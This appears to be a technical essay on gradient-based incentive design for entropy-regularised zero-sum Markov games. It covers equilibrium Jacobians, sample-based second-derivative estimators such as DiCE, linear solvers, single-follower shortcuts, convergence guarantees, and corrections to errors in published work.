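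The same argument limits how fast the equilibrium can move. For a single incentive parameter, if the curvature is at least α in every direction, the length of dφ*/dθ is at most the length of ∇θu divided by α. In the bonus game, α is 4λ. At λ = 0.01 the bound is about 17.7, but the actual length is 0.18. The bound is loose because it ignores the interaction between the players, which in this game limits the equilibrium's movement much more than the curvature does. At λ = 0 the curvature is zero, but the matrix is still invertible because its off-diagonal entries are 4 and −4, so the equilibrium of the unregularised game still has a derivative at θ = 0, equal to −0.125.

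Strict curvature is therefore sufficient but not necessary for J to be invertible. Without regularisation, however, J is not guaranteed to have an inverse. Liu and colleagues point out that J becomes singular when the equilibria form a continuous region. Every slope stays at zero along such a region, so J maps that direction to zero. They propose modelling the players as imperfectly rational, which adds an entropy-like term and restores a single equilibrium.

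Wang and colleagues include a curvature condition in an appendix, for an example in which each player has a single parameter. As printed, it requires J to be positive definite, meaning that xᵀJx is positive for every x other than zero. No equilibrium can satisfy this, because both players maximise their values, which makes the diagonal entries of J zero or negative (−4λ in the bonus game). The condition makes sense if J is replaced by −J. This correction doesn't affect the bounds derived from the condition, because they depend only on the size of the inverse, which is the same for J and −J.

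### Parameters that do nothing

The curvature argument does not hold for tabular softmax policies, one of the most common ways to represent a policy. These policies compute action probabilities from a table of scores, and adding the same amount to every score in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged. The values and their gradients don't change either, so J maps this shift to zero and has no inverse.

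The bonus game shows this in miniature. With two scores for the row player in place of p, the row player's own block at θ = 0 is

| | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| **First slope** | −λ/4 | λ/4 |
| **Second slope** | λ/4 | −λ/4 |

Each row adds up to zero, so raising both scores together has no effect, and the determinant is zero.

The own blocks have the same form in a Markov game. A player that switches from its best response π* to another policy π loses exactly λ times the KL divergence of π from π*, summed over states and weighted by the expected discounted number of visits to each state. Differentiating this loss twice at π* gives the curvature. For a state with n visits, the diagonal entry for action a is −λnπ(a)(1 − π(a)) and the entry for actions a and b is λnπ(a)π(b). The rows again sum to zero. Even after the redundancy is removed, small errors in J can have large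 effects on the solution where the curvature is close to zero, which happens in states the players rarely reach and for actions they rarely choose.

Each player has one redundant direction per state. Zheng and colleagues' small problem has ten redundant directions in total, so the 30 scores describe only 20 independent features of the policies. Zheng and colleagues use tabular softmax policies in that problem and compare their method with Differentiable Arbitrating, whose formula fails on such policies if applied literally.

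This redundancy doesn't affect the hypergradient. The system for w still has solutions because the designer's loss doesn't change along the redundant directions either. There are infinitely many solutions, but they differ only by a constant added to every entry for a given player and state. The slopes within a state always sum to zero, and so do their derivatives with respect to θ, so the constant drops out of the hypergradient. In a game with a continuous region of equilibria, by contrast, moving along the region changes the policies and can change the designer's loss.

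To get a unique solution, a programmer can fix one score per state at zero, which leaves a 20-by-20 matrix in this example, or take the shortest solution. Subtracting a small number from every diagonal entry of J also makes it invertible, but slightly distorts the gradient. Neural network policies may need this treatment too, because different weights can produce the same policy. In a network with rectified linear units, for example, doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the policy unchanged.

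Using the probabilities themselves as parameters removes the redundancy, but the probabilities in a state must sum to one. A player therefore can't raise one without lowering another, and at the equilibrium the slopes with respect to the individual probabilities are equal rather than zero. *What game are we playing?* adds one unknown per player, a Lagrange multiplier equal to this common slope, and includes the condition that the probabilities sum to one in the enlarged system.

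Liu and colleagues start from a different description of the equilibrium. If h is one round of learning, in which each player shifts probability towards its better actions, then the equilibrium strategies x* are those that another round leaves unchanged, so x* = h(x*). Differentiating this gives

dx*/dθ = (I − ∇xh)⁻¹ ∇θh,

where I is the identity matrix. The calculation that split p′ into the bonus and the column player's retreat has the same structure, with a best response in place of a round of learning.

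Even with the redundancy gone, many changes to the incentives have no effect on behaviour. Zheng and colleagues' 45 incentive parameters act on only 20 independent features of the policies, so at any θ there are at least 25 independent ways to change the incentives without moving the equilibrium, to a first approximation. In a single-round game, one of these is to raise all of the row player's payoffs by the same amount. *What game are we playing?* gives the same fact as a reason why observed behaviour generally can't reveal the payoffs behind it. Quite different incentives may therefore serve a designer equally well.

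### In what sense is this a first-order method?

Wang and colleagues call Differentiable Arbitrating a first-order method, while Zheng and colleagues list it as requiring both first- and second-order information. These descriptions refer to different levels of the problem. The second-order information enters through the equilibrium Jacobian, which consists of second derivatives.

At the upper level, the designer's update uses the gradient of the loss and nothing more:

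θ ← θ − β × hypergradient,

where β is the step size. A second-order method for the designer, such as Newton's method, would also use the second derivatives of the loss in θ. Computing those means differentiating the formula for dφ*/dθ once more, which brings in third derivatives of the players' values. Wang and colleagues avoid this, and their main comparison is with zeroth-order methods, which use only the value of the loss.

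This approach requires second derivatives at the lower level. A player has no reason to move when the slope of its objective is zero, so predicting how it will respond to a change in incentives requires knowing how that slope changes. Zheng and colleagues object to the amount of computation involved. Two policies with 5,000 weights each have an equilibrium Jacobian with 100 million entries, and the computation needed to solve a general linear system grows with the cube of the number of weights.

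The adjoint form makes the computation somewhat easier, because iterative solvers need only the product of the matrix with a given vector. Automatic differentiation can compute this product without building the matrix if the players' values are available as a differentiable program. But fewer solvers work here than in single-agent problems. The conjugate gradient method, which is common in those problems, requires a symmetric matrix that is positive or negative definite, and J is generally not symmetric. Rewriting the system in terms of V¹ alone makes the matrix symmetric but no longer definite, since V¹ curves downwards in one player's parameters and upwards in the other's. Solvers for general matrices still work, though they usually need more memory or more steps. In most Markov games the designer also has no formula for the players' values and must therefore estimate ∇φu and ∇θu from sampled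 play.

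## How can the gradient be estimated from sampled play?

A player's value is an average over trajectories, the sequences of states and actions in complete plays of the game. A designer can estimate this average by running the game many times. Its derivative with respect to the policy parameters φ is harder to estimate, because changing φ changes the probability of each trajectory, and the recorded games all come from the current policies.

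The score-function identity turns this derivative into another average over the same recordings. Let D(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ and R(τ) its discounted return, and suppose for now that R does not depend on φ. The derivative of D equals D times the derivative of log D, so

∇φ Σ D(τ)R(τ) = Σ D(τ)R(τ) ∇φ log D(τ) = E[R(τ) ∇φ log D(τ)].

D(τ) multiplies together the probability of the starting state, the players' action probabilities and the game's transition probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum in which only the action probabilities depend on φ, so the designer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. What remains for player i is its score,

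Sⁱ = Σₜ ∇φⁱ log πⁱ(aₜⁱ|sₜ),

which is the direction in parameter space that makes the player's recorded actions more likely.

### The derivatives in the hypergradient

Wang and colleagues apply the identity to every derivative of the players' values in the formula. Let Rⁱ now be player i's regularised return, which includes the entropy terms, and let S stack the scores of both players. Leaving out some terms that average to zero, their estimators are

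∂Vⁱ/∂φⁱ = E[Rⁱ Sⁱ],

∂²Vⁱ/∂θ∂φⁱ = E[Sⁱ (∂Rⁱ/∂θ)ᵀ],

∂²Vⁱ/∂φ∂φⁱ = E[Rⁱ (Sⁱ Sᵀ + ∂Sⁱ/∂φ) + Sⁱ (∂Rⁱ/∂φ)ᵀ].

The top line is the ordinary policy gradient. The mixed derivative in θ and φ is nearly as simple, because θ affects only the rewards once the policies are fixed. The second derivative in φ, which supplies the entries of the equilibrium Jacobian, comes from differentiating the policy gradient. Differentiating the trajectory probabilities gives the extra factor Sᵀ, and differentiating the score gives the second derivatives of the log-policies. The last term appears because the entropy bonus makes the return itself depend on φ.

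The off-diagonal blocks reduce to E[Rⁱ Sⁱ (S⁻ⁱ)ᵀ] because player i's log-policy does not depend on the opponent's parameters and the entropy term averages to zero. The interaction between the players therefore appears in the data as a correlation between the return and the product of their scores.

The bonus game at θ = 0 is an example. With the probabilities p and q as parameters, a player's score is 2 when it plays its first side and −2 when it plays its second. If the sides match, the row player wins 1 and the scores multiply to 4. If they differ, it loses 1 and the scores multiply to −4. The product of return and scores is therefore 4 in every round, which matches the entry found by algebra. The estimate of the mixed derivative is noisier. ∂R¹/∂θ is 1 when play lands on the bonus cell and 0 otherwise, so a round contributes 2 with probability ¼ and 0 otherwise. The average is the correct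 value, ½, but the designer needs 300 rounds to reduce the standard error to 0.05.

### What the designer has to observe

In addition to recorded states and actions, the designer needs the players' policies as differentiable functions to compute scores and their derivatives. Getting these policies is easy if the designer trains the players itself, but usually impossible if the players are people or other companies' programs. The designer also needs both players' rewards and the entropy weight λ, because the regularised return multiplies the scores.

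The derivative of the rewards with respect to θ is usually the easiest part, because the designer wrote the incentive. In Wang and colleagues' grid games, θ is the value of certain coins or pools of water, so the derivative of a player's return with respect to one coin's value is 1 (before discounting) if that player collects the coin, −1 if the opponent does, and 0 if nobody does.

The designer also needs ∇φf, which Wang and colleagues treat as known. When the loss is an expected count, such as the expected number of times a sentinel enters restricted cells, the designer can estimate this gradient with the same identity, by averaging the product of the count and S.

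### What automatic differentiation leaves out

Deep-learning software can compute derivatives automatically, but most policy-gradient programs are written so that only the first derivative is correct. The programmer writes the loss as R̂ Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ), where R̂ is the return entered as a plain number. Differentiating this once gives R̂S, the correct policy gradient. Differentiating it again gives only R̂ ∂S/∂φ, without the term R S Sᵀ. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes the error to the software treating the sampled trajectories as fixed, although their probabilities depend on φ.

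In a game, this error removes the players' reactions to each other, because the off-diagonal blocks consist entirely of the missing term. In the bonus game at λ = 0.5, if the program adds the entropy as an exact formula, the estimated Jacobian has −2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The designer then gets +0.25 for p′ instead of −0.05, as if the column player never reacted.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018) show in *DiCE* that constructing a new loss for the second derivative also fails if the payoff depends directly on the policy parameters. In their example, a variable is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the payoff is 1 − p when the variable is 1 and 1 + p when it is 0. The expected payoff is 1 + p − 2p², whose second derivative is −4, but the method gives −2. They warn that entropy-regularised objectives have the same problem. The missing term there is Sⁱ(∂Rⁱ/∂φ)ᵀ,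 which supplies the whole diagonal of the Jacobian in the bonus game.

Their remedy is to multiply each reward by

exp(L − stop(L)),

where L is the sum of the log-probabilities of all actions up to that reward, by both players, and stop(L) is the same number with its derivative set to zero. The factor always equals 1, so it leaves the value of the objective unchanged, but its derivative is the score. Because the factor survives differentiation, the software brings in the score again each time, and Foerster and colleagues prove that the estimates are unbiased at every order. A designer can write one such objective for each player, keep the entropy terms differentiable, and differentiate first in that player's parameters and then in everyone's.

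Foerster and colleagues checked the method on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated two-action game whose derivatives can be computed exactly. With 100,000 samples, the correlation between estimated and exact values was 0.999 for the gradient and 0.97 for the second derivatives.

### Noise grows with the length of the game

Unbiased estimates can still be very noisy. Suppose the players repeat matching pennies T times, with p = q = ½ in every round and no discounting or entropy. The off-diagonal entry is then 4T. If the designer multiplies the whole trajectory's return by both players' scores, each summed over all T rounds, as in Wang and colleagues' formula, the variance of one estimate is (T + 3 − 4/T) times the square of the true value.

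| Rounds in a trajectory | True entry | Standard deviation of one estimate | Trajectories for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 20 | 54 | 720 |
| 25 | 100 | 528 | 2,784 |
| 100 | 400 | 4,059 | 10,296 |

Estimating one entry of the matrix takes about 70,000 rounds of play when episodes last 25 rounds, as they do in Wang and colleagues' test games. The estimate is noisy because it multiplies each reward by the scores of actions that did not affect it.

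Some of the noise is easy to remove. An action cannot affect an earlier reward, so DiCE pairs each reward only with actions taken before it or at the same step. Subtracting a baseline, or typical return, from the observed return also reduces noise without changing the average estimate, and Foerster and colleagues found this essential for accurate estimates. But methods that leave first-derivative estimates unbiased may introduce bias here. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022), which studies derivatives taken through a learning step, shows that the usual state-dependent baseline introduces bias when combined with the terms that correct for sampling.

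*Loaded DiCE* (Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster, 2019) replaces the return in DiCE with the advantage, the amount by which an action's expected return exceeds the average for that state. On random single-agent problems with five states and four actions, its estimates approached the true derivatives with far fewer samples than DiCE's when the values were exact. When the values have to be learned, errors in them bias the estimates. The paper also adds a second discount factor, which reduces the weight of earlier actions in the higher-order derivatives. A factor of 1 keeps their full weight and adds no bias, while a factor of 0 ignores them. In two tests that trained simulated robots to adapt quickly to new tasks, a factor of 1 made the estimates too noisy, and a low but nonzero factor made learning noticeably faster in one of the tests.

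At the equilibrium of a zero-sum game, a small change in either player's policy in a later state has no first-order effect on the value there, because that player is already at its best response and the opponent's value is the negative of its own. The terms that pair a later action's advantage with an earlier action's score therefore average to zero, provided the policies are flexible enough for the value's slopes to be zero in every state. Dropping these terms adds no bias at the exact equilibrium, but it does elsewhere. In repeated matching pennies, using advantages and only same-round scores gives an estimate of exactly 4T from every trajectory.

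### The inverse of a noisy matrix is biased

Inverting an unbiased estimate of the Jacobian gives a biased estimate of the Jacobian's inverse. Suppose the designer uses the formula above to estimate the Jacobian from a single round of the bonus game at θ = 0 and λ = 0.5.

| | Estimate if the sides match | Estimate if they differ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row player's slope, change in q** | 6 | 2 | 4 |
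| **Column player's slope, change in p** | −2 | −6 | −4 |
| **Both diagonal entries** | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The two cases are equally likely, so every entry is unbiased. If the designer uses the exact ∇θu and solves for p′, it gets −0.125 when the sides match and 0 when they differ. The average is −0.0625 instead of −0.05, and averaging more single-round answers doesn't remove this bias. If the same round also supplies the estimate of ∇θu, the errors are correlated and the bias grows, with an average of −0.125.

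The designer should therefore average the matrices before solving. Averaging ten rounds in each matrix, with the exact ∇θu, reduces the error from 25 per cent to about 2 per cent. Wang and colleagues keep terms in their formula that average to zero. In this example those terms cancel the noise, so one round gives the exact matrix, but only because the game is symmetric at θ = 0. In larger games, sampling noise can change the sign of a curvature close to zero, and the solution may then be very large and point in the wrong direction.

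### Solving the system without building the matrix

A laptop can instantly solve a linear system with the 30-by-30 Jacobian from Zheng and colleagues' small test problem. But for policies with 100,000 network weights in total, the matrix has ten billion entries and takes up 40 gigabytes at four bytes an entry. Solving that system by elimination takes on the order of 10¹⁵ operations, and the designer must do it at every update.

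An iterative solver for the adjoint system ∇φuᵀw = ∇φf needs only the product ∇φuᵀw for its current guess w. The program can compute this product by differentiating the scalar wᵀu in φ, where u is the vector of slopes, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. *Unifying Gradient Estimators for Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) describes the same technique for meta-learning and notes that any bias or noise in the second derivatives carries over into the final gradient.

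The simplest solver repeats the update

w ← w + η(∇φuᵀw − ∇φf)

with a small step size η. Starting from w = 0 and stopping after k steps gives the first k terms of a Neumann series, the matrix version of 1/(1 − x) = 1 + x + x² + …. It converges if every eigenvalue μ of the Jacobian has a negative real part and η is below 2|Re μ|/|μ|² for all of them. Strict curvature guarantees negative real parts in a zero-sum game, but the interaction between the players makes the eigenvalues complex and forces η to be small.

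In the bonus game at θ = 0, the eigenvalues are −4λ ± 4i, so the step size η must be below λ/(2(1 + λ²)). Even with the best η, each step multiplies the error by 1/√(1 + λ²). Reducing the error a hundredfold takes 42 steps at λ = 0.5, 926 at λ = 0.1 and about 92,000 at λ = 0.01. The previous section used a series of this kind when it traced the players' reactions one after another. That series diverged at λ = 0.5 because its step size was effectively 0.5, above the limit of 0.2.

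The conjugate gradient method usually needs far fewer steps. The designer can give it the symmetric definite matrix it requires by multiplying both sides of the system by the Jacobian, J:

J Jᵀ w = J ∇φf.

In the bonus game, J Jᵀ is a multiple of the identity, and the method finishes in one step. In general, using J Jᵀ in place of J squares the condition number, which determines how sensitive the solution is to errors and how slowly iterative methods converge. GMRES, a solver for general matrices, avoids this squaring by storing all its earlier search directions and finding the best combination of them. Strict curvature ensures that GMRES makes progress at every step.

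One advantage of the Neumann series is that the designer can draw a fresh batch of trajectories for each step. The errors in the sampled matrices are then independent, so the result is an unbiased estimate of the truncated series. The only bias comes from stopping early, although noise can build up over many steps. Conjugate gradient and GMRES assume a fixed matrix, so the designer has to reuse one batch and accept the bias from inverting a noisy matrix.

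### A shortcut when there is only one follower

With a single follower and no opponent, the designer can avoid the linear system altogether. The follower's optimal policy π* is a softmax of Q(s, a)/λ, where Q(s, a) is its expected return after taking action a in state s. Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, differentiate this expression directly:

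dπ*(a|s)/dθ = π*(a|s) ∂θA(s, a)/λ.

Here A(s, a) is the follower's advantage, and ∂θ is the derivative with the follower's policy held fixed. We can hold it fixed because the follower is at its optimum, where small changes in policy don't affect its value to first order. For the single player in the second section, who chooses between rewards θ and 0, ∂θA is 1 − p for the first action, and the formula gives the same slope as in that section, p(1 − p)/λ.

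If θ changes only the rewards, ∂θQ(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of the rewards' derivatives from that point on. To estimate ∂θA, the designer samples two runs from state s, one in which the follower starts with action a and one in which it chooses its own first action. The designer adds up the derivatives along each run and subtracts the second sum from the first. The algorithm HPGD (hyper policy gradient descent) ends each run at a random time chosen so that stopping early does not bias the estimate. The factor 1/λ amplifies the noise when the follower is close to fully rational.

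Thoma and colleagues' method requires much less access than Differentiable Arbitrating. The designer watches trajectories and needs neither the follower's policy parameters nor its learning algorithm. There can be many followers, as long as each solves its own problem. If a follower's policy is a distance δ from optimal, the bias in the gradient is at most proportional to δ. The method builds on *Adaptive Model Design for Markov Decision Process* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which uses the same derivative but needs access to the follower's computations. *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) uses a similar closed form, with a KL penalty, to find incentives that make two followers' behaviour easier to distinguish.

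A designer who also controls the training can save more computation. For a follower that learns by soft Q-learning, a sampling-based method, Thoma and colleagues stop the training at a random time and reweight the result to correct for stopping early. This takes on the order of K² training steps on average, instead of K·2ᴷ, to reach a bias of about 2^(−K/2). Ignoring constants, that is 100 steps instead of 10,240 when K = 10, but the variance of the gradient estimate grows in proportion to K.

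The designer, or leader, may be able to estimate the gradient without knowing the follower's reward function. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (2025), by Ma, Han and colleagues, considers a leader who offers side payments for certain actions in certain states. Each payment is added to the unknown reward, so the derivative of the total reward with respect to the payment is 1 whatever the follower's preferences are. The paper shows that the derivative of Q(s, a) with respect to the reward for another state–action pair is the discounted number of times the follower will go on to visit that pair. The leader can estimate these visit counts by watching the follower play. The method requires that the follower choose actions by softmax and that the leader know the follower's temperature λ. When the leader computes the gradient exactly, the amount of computation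 grows in proportion to the number of state–action pairs it pays for.

### Why two coupled players break the shortcut

In a zero-sum game, each player's equilibrium policy is still a softmax of its expected payoffs, but those payoffs depend on the opponent, who also reacts to θ. Applying the single-follower formula to the row player in the bonus game gives

p′ = p(1 − p)q/λ = 1/(8λ),

which leaves out the column player's retreat and so has the wrong sign at λ = 0.5. Zheng and colleagues conclude that HPGD's hypergradient formula does not apply to these games.

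Observed play also reveals less when there are two players. Suppose the stakes in matching pennies are k instead of 1. The players mix evenly for every k, so a designer who sees only their actions cannot tell one game from another. But the derivative at θ = 0 is

p′ = (λ − k)/(8(λ² + k²)).

At λ = 0.5 this is −0.05 when k = 1 and +0.10 when k = 0.25. The same bonus therefore moves the row player in opposite directions in two games that look identical to an observer who sees only the play. With a single follower, the designer can infer from its choice probabilities how strongly it prefers one action to another, and its response depends only on those preferences. In a game, the response also depends on how much each player's payoffs change when the opponent changes strategy, which the designer can learn only by seeing the rewards or trying different incentives.

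Part of the shortcut still works if the designer knows the rewards. In a zero-sum equilibrium, the players' future adjustments have no first-order effect on the value of any state, so the designer can estimate how that value changes with θ while holding both policies fixed, as HPGD does for one follower. The designer then only has to account for reactions within the current state, where each player's payoffs depend on the other's mix of actions. This requires solving one small linear system per state, with one unknown for each action of each player, as *What game are we playing?* does for a single-round game. Zheng and colleagues' test problem would need five systems with six unknowns each instead of one with 30.

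This simplification requires the designer to estimate the expected return for every pair of actions in each state it considers, and errors in those estimates bias the solution as before. It also depends on the game being zero-sum. If the players' payoffs did not cancel, one player's adjustment in a later state could change the other's value to first order, and the designer would have to solve for all the states together.

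## What has been proved about convergence, and to what?

Wang and colleagues cite published theorems showing that certain solvers bring the players to the regularised equilibrium, and prove that the hypergradient then shrinks towards zero as the designer follows it. The results about the players are strong but cover only games whose states can be listed in a table and whose payoffs are known exactly. The result about the designer is weaker than it may seem, because a small hypergradient does not mean that the incentives are good.

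### How quickly do the players reach equilibrium?

The policy extragradient method, which Cen and colleagues published in 2021, has two loops. The outer loop improves a guess at the value of every state, which turns each state into a single-round game. The inner loop solves those games. Each player repeatedly changes its policy π by the rule

new π(a) ∝ π(a)^(1−ηλ) exp(ηu(a)),

where u(a) is the expected payoff of action a against the opponent and η is the step size. A policy that this rule leaves unchanged is the softmax of u/λ, as at the regularised equilibrium.

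An extragradient method adds a trial step to each update. Each player first updates against the opponent's current policy, then returns to its original policy and updates against the opponent's trial policy. This damps the cycling that occurs when each player responds to what the other has just stopped doing. In the bonus game at θ = 0 and λ = 0.01, updates without the trial step converge only if η is below about 0.02, and even with the best η they need about 92,000 iterations to bring the policies a hundred times closer to equilibrium. With the trial step, the theorem allows η up to about 0.5, and about 1,850 iterations are enough.

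Cen, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, merge the two loops into one that updates policies and values together. Their method, entropy-regularised optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU), changes the values more slowly than the policies so that the players face nearly constant payoffs. The table gives the number of iterations that suffice for each method, omitting constants and minor logarithmic factors. |S| is the number of states, and ε is the players' combined gain from deviating.

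| Method | Regularised equilibrium | Equilibrium of the original game |
|---|---|---|
| Policy extragradient | log²(1/ε) / (λ(1 − γ)²) | 1 / ((1 − γ)³ε) |
| Regularised OMWU | \|S\| log(1/ε) / (λ(1 − γ)⁴) | \|S\| / ((1 − γ)⁵ε) |

Halving λ doubles both numbers in the middle column. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the first by 100 and the second by 10,000. The last column has no λ because λ must shrink in proportion to ε when the original game is the target.

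Both guarantees apply to the players' final policies. Many older results cover only the average of the policies over all iterations, which is of little use with neural networks because averaging two networks' weights does not average their policies.

The constants also matter. In a game with five states, three actions per player, rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, a designer might want every action value to be within 0.01 of its equilibrium value. For this accuracy, the published bounds give about 200,000 inner iterations for the policy extragradient method and about 2.5 trillion for OMWU. The OMWU figure is so large because the theorem limits η to (1 − γ)³/(32,000|S|), about 6 × 10⁻⁹ here. Cen and colleagues describe this limit as a worst case and expect some problems to allow larger steps, but the current guarantee does not indicate how long training will take.

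Wang and colleagues restate both results with the right rates but some misprints. The most serious is in the pseudocode, which multiplies the value of the next state by λ instead of γ. With λ = 0.1, a program that followed it would solve a game in which a reward one step ahead counts for a tenth of an immediate one. The pseudocode for OMWU also starts the values at λ(log|A₁| + log|A₂|), where the original has a minus sign. Their condition for the policy extragradient method compares the sizes of two state spaces, while the original compares the players' numbers of actions.

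### How accurate do the policies have to be?

A small gain from deviating does not guarantee the accurate policies the designer needs. In the regularised game, if the players' combined gain from deviating is ε, each player's KL divergence from equilibrium in the starting state is at most ε/λ. By Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability by the KL divergence, an action's probability in that state can be wrong by at most √(ε/(2λ)). With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, this bound is about 22 percentage points.

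Getting within one point requires ε = 0.00002. This smaller ε multiplies the iteration bound for the policy extragradient method by about 5.5, since the bound depends on ε only through a logarithm. The OMWU theorem also bounds the KL divergence directly, so a designer can use it without this conversion.

Both theorems assume that each player knows the exact expected payoff of each of its actions against the opponent's current policy. Kalogiannis and colleagues drop that assumption and prove that players who estimate their gradients from sampled play reach an approximate Nash equilibrium. Their result also covers players whose utility depends on how often they visit each state, instead of being a sum of rewards. The number of samples needed is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/(1 − γ) and the numbers of states and actions. This grows much faster in 1/ε than a logarithm would, so reaching the high accuracy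 that a hypergradient needs may take many samples.

### Why does the hypergradient shrink?

Write F(θ) for f(θ, φ*(θ)), the designer's loss once the players have reached equilibrium, and g for its gradient in θ, the hypergradient. Wang and colleagues assume that F always lies between −M and M and that it is L-smooth, which means that g changes by at most L times any change in θ. An L-smooth function satisfies

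F(θ + d) ≤ F(θ) + gᵀd + (L/2)‖d‖².

The designer takes the step d = −g/L, which gives

F(θₖ₊₁) ≤ F(θₖ) − ‖gₖ‖²/(2L).

Each update therefore lowers the loss by at least ‖gₖ‖²/(2L). The loss can fall by at most 2M in total, so the squared gradients from update 0 to update T add up to no more than 4LM. The smallest of them cannot exceed their average, and so

min ‖gₖ‖² ≤ 4LM/(T + 1).

With L = 10 and M = 1, the designer must solve the game 4,000 times to guarantee a squared gradient of at most 0.01, or a gradient of length at most 0.1. Halving that length takes 16,000 solutions. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, as when it is the share of a grid left unexplored, it can fall by at most 1, and the counts drop to 2,000 and 8,000. These are worst cases, and Wang and colleagues' experiments used only a handful of updates.

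Wang and colleagues conclude that some subsequence of the gradients tends to zero, but their proof implies slightly more. The sum of all the squared gradients stays below 4LM however many steps the designer takes, so the whole sequence tends to zero. θ may still not converge, because it could drift forever in ever smaller steps.

The theorem also leaves out limits on θ. Wang and colleagues require rewards between −1 and 1, which restricts the bonus game to values of θ from −2 to 0. A designer who wants the row player to use its first row 40 per cent of the time would need θ = 1. The best permitted value is θ = 0, where the gradient is −0.025, so the best permitted incentive is not a stationary point. The usual fix is to move θ back to the nearest permitted value after each step and change the definition of a stationary point to match.

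### What happens when the gradient is only approximate?

The theorem treats every equilibrium and every gradient as exact, but a solver stops after finitely many iterations. Suppose the designer uses g + e instead of g, where the error e is never longer than δ. Substituting this into the inequality above gives

F(θₖ₊₁) ≤ F(θₖ) − ‖gₖ‖²/(2L) + ‖eₖ‖²/(2L),

and the bound becomes

min ‖gₖ‖² ≤ 4LM/(T + 1) + δ².

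If δ = 0.1, no number of updates can guarantee a gradient shorter than 0.1. If δ = 0.07, the designer can still guarantee a gradient of length at most 0.1, but needs about 7,800 solutions instead of 4,000.

Random errors that average to zero do less harm, because the designer can reduce their effect by taking smaller steps. Smaller steps do not remove systematic errors, which come from stopping the solver early, inverting a noisy estimate of the equilibrium Jacobian, and using software that drops terms from the second derivatives. Wang and colleagues prove convergence for the exact formula but estimate its terms from sampled play, so their theorem does not establish how close to zero their own gradients will get.

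### Is the designer's loss smooth?

Neither λ nor γ appears in Wang and colleagues' bound, but both affect L. The single player choosing between rewards θ and 0 illustrates the effect of λ. If the designer wants the first action, the loss can be −p. The second derivative of p is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)/λ², and its largest absolute value is 0.096/λ². L is therefore 9.6 at λ = 0.1, close to the value in the example above. At λ = 0.01, L is 962, and the number of solutions that the theorem requires rises from about 3,850 to 385,000.

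Wang and colleagues support the smoothness assumption with their one-parameter appendix example, whose curvature condition on the equilibrium Jacobian J has the wrong sign.

The repaired condition is that, for some ρ > 0,

xᵀJx ≤ −ρ‖x‖² for every x, at every equilibrium φ*(θ).

In the bonus game the diagonal entries of J are −λ/(p(1 − p)) and −λ/(q(1 − q)), so the condition holds with ρ = 4λ at every θ. Tabular softmax policies satisfy the condition only if their redundant scores are removed.

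The appendix has two other errors that changing the sign does not fix. It gives ρ as a lower bound on the absolute value of the determinant of J, but the condition guarantees only ρ², which is smaller when ρ is below 1. It also leaves out the change in the players' policies when it compares derivatives at two values of θ.

A corrected argument works for any number of parameters. Let G be an upper limit on the size of ∇θu, the matrix that describes how the incentives change the players' slopes. Suppose that ∇θu and J change by at most K times the distance between two equilibria, measured in θ and φ together. Suppose also that the gradient of f has length at most G_f and changes by at most L_f times that distance. The repaired condition limits the inverse of J to 1/ρ, so the equilibrium moves at a rate of at most G/ρ. Applying the product rule to the hypergradient then gives

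L ≤ (1 + G/ρ)²(L_f + G_f K/ρ).

For small ρ this bound grows as 1/ρ³.

The assumption is reasonable for tabular policies. If λ is positive and the rewards and f are smooth, the equilibrium changes smoothly with θ, so F has some finite L on any closed and bounded range of incentives. But a designer usually can't compute a useful value for L. With γ = 0.9, λ = 0.1 and rewards between −1 and 1, two action values in the same state can differ by about 20, which makes one action e²⁰⁰ times as likely as the other. The curvature in the softmax scores is then so close to zero that the bound on L is useless, even though F may be nearly flat.

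The designer needs L to choose the step size. Without it, the designer could try a step, solve the game again, and halve the step if the loss has not fallen enough. This requires extra solutions of the game, which are not included in the theorem's count.

### Does the theorem cover the algorithm in the experiments?

Wang and colleagues ran a different algorithm, DASAC, because they considered both solvers with guarantees impractical. It replaces the policy table with neural networks, drops the trial step, and adjusts λ during training. No theorem shows that DASAC reaches the equilibrium, so it does not meet the condition that the solver "has convergence guarantee".

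Dropping the trial step may be the least serious of these problems. Cen and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Sokota and colleagues that regularised updates converge in single-round games without the trial step, if the step size is small enough. This agrees with the bonus game, where the plain updates converged, though slowly. The result does not extend to neural networks in a Markov game.

DASAC adjusts each player's λ to keep its entropy near a target, so λ depends on θ, but the hypergradient formula treats λ as fixed. In the earlier example of a single player with rewards θ and 0, if λ is always tuned to give the same entropy, doubling a positive θ doubles λ and leaves p unchanged. The true derivative of p is therefore zero, while the formula gives p(1 − p)/λ. With many states, the tuning fixes only the average entropy, so incentives can still change the policies, but the formula still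 omits part of the response. Freezing λ before computing the gradient, and keeping it at that value for the next solution, would remove the discrepancy.

### What is a stationary point worth?

A stationary point is a value of θ where the hypergradient is zero. The theorem guarantees only an approximate stationary point, and how useful that is depends on the scale of the problem. In the bonus game, a designer who wants 60 per cent use of the first row has a hypergradient of 0.025 at θ = 0. Its square is about 0.0006, well below a tolerance of 0.01, so θ = 0 already satisfies the guarantee before the designer makes any change.

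A point on a plateau can meet the guarantee even when the loss there is close to its worst. For the single player at λ = 0.1, the squared gradient is below 0.01 whenever θ is below −0.46. At θ = −1, the player takes the desired action about once in 22,000 choices, and the gradient is 0.00045. Steps of 1/L will leave this plateau, but only after about 2,100 solutions, so a designer who stops when the gradient looks small will wrongly conclude that the incentive is finished.

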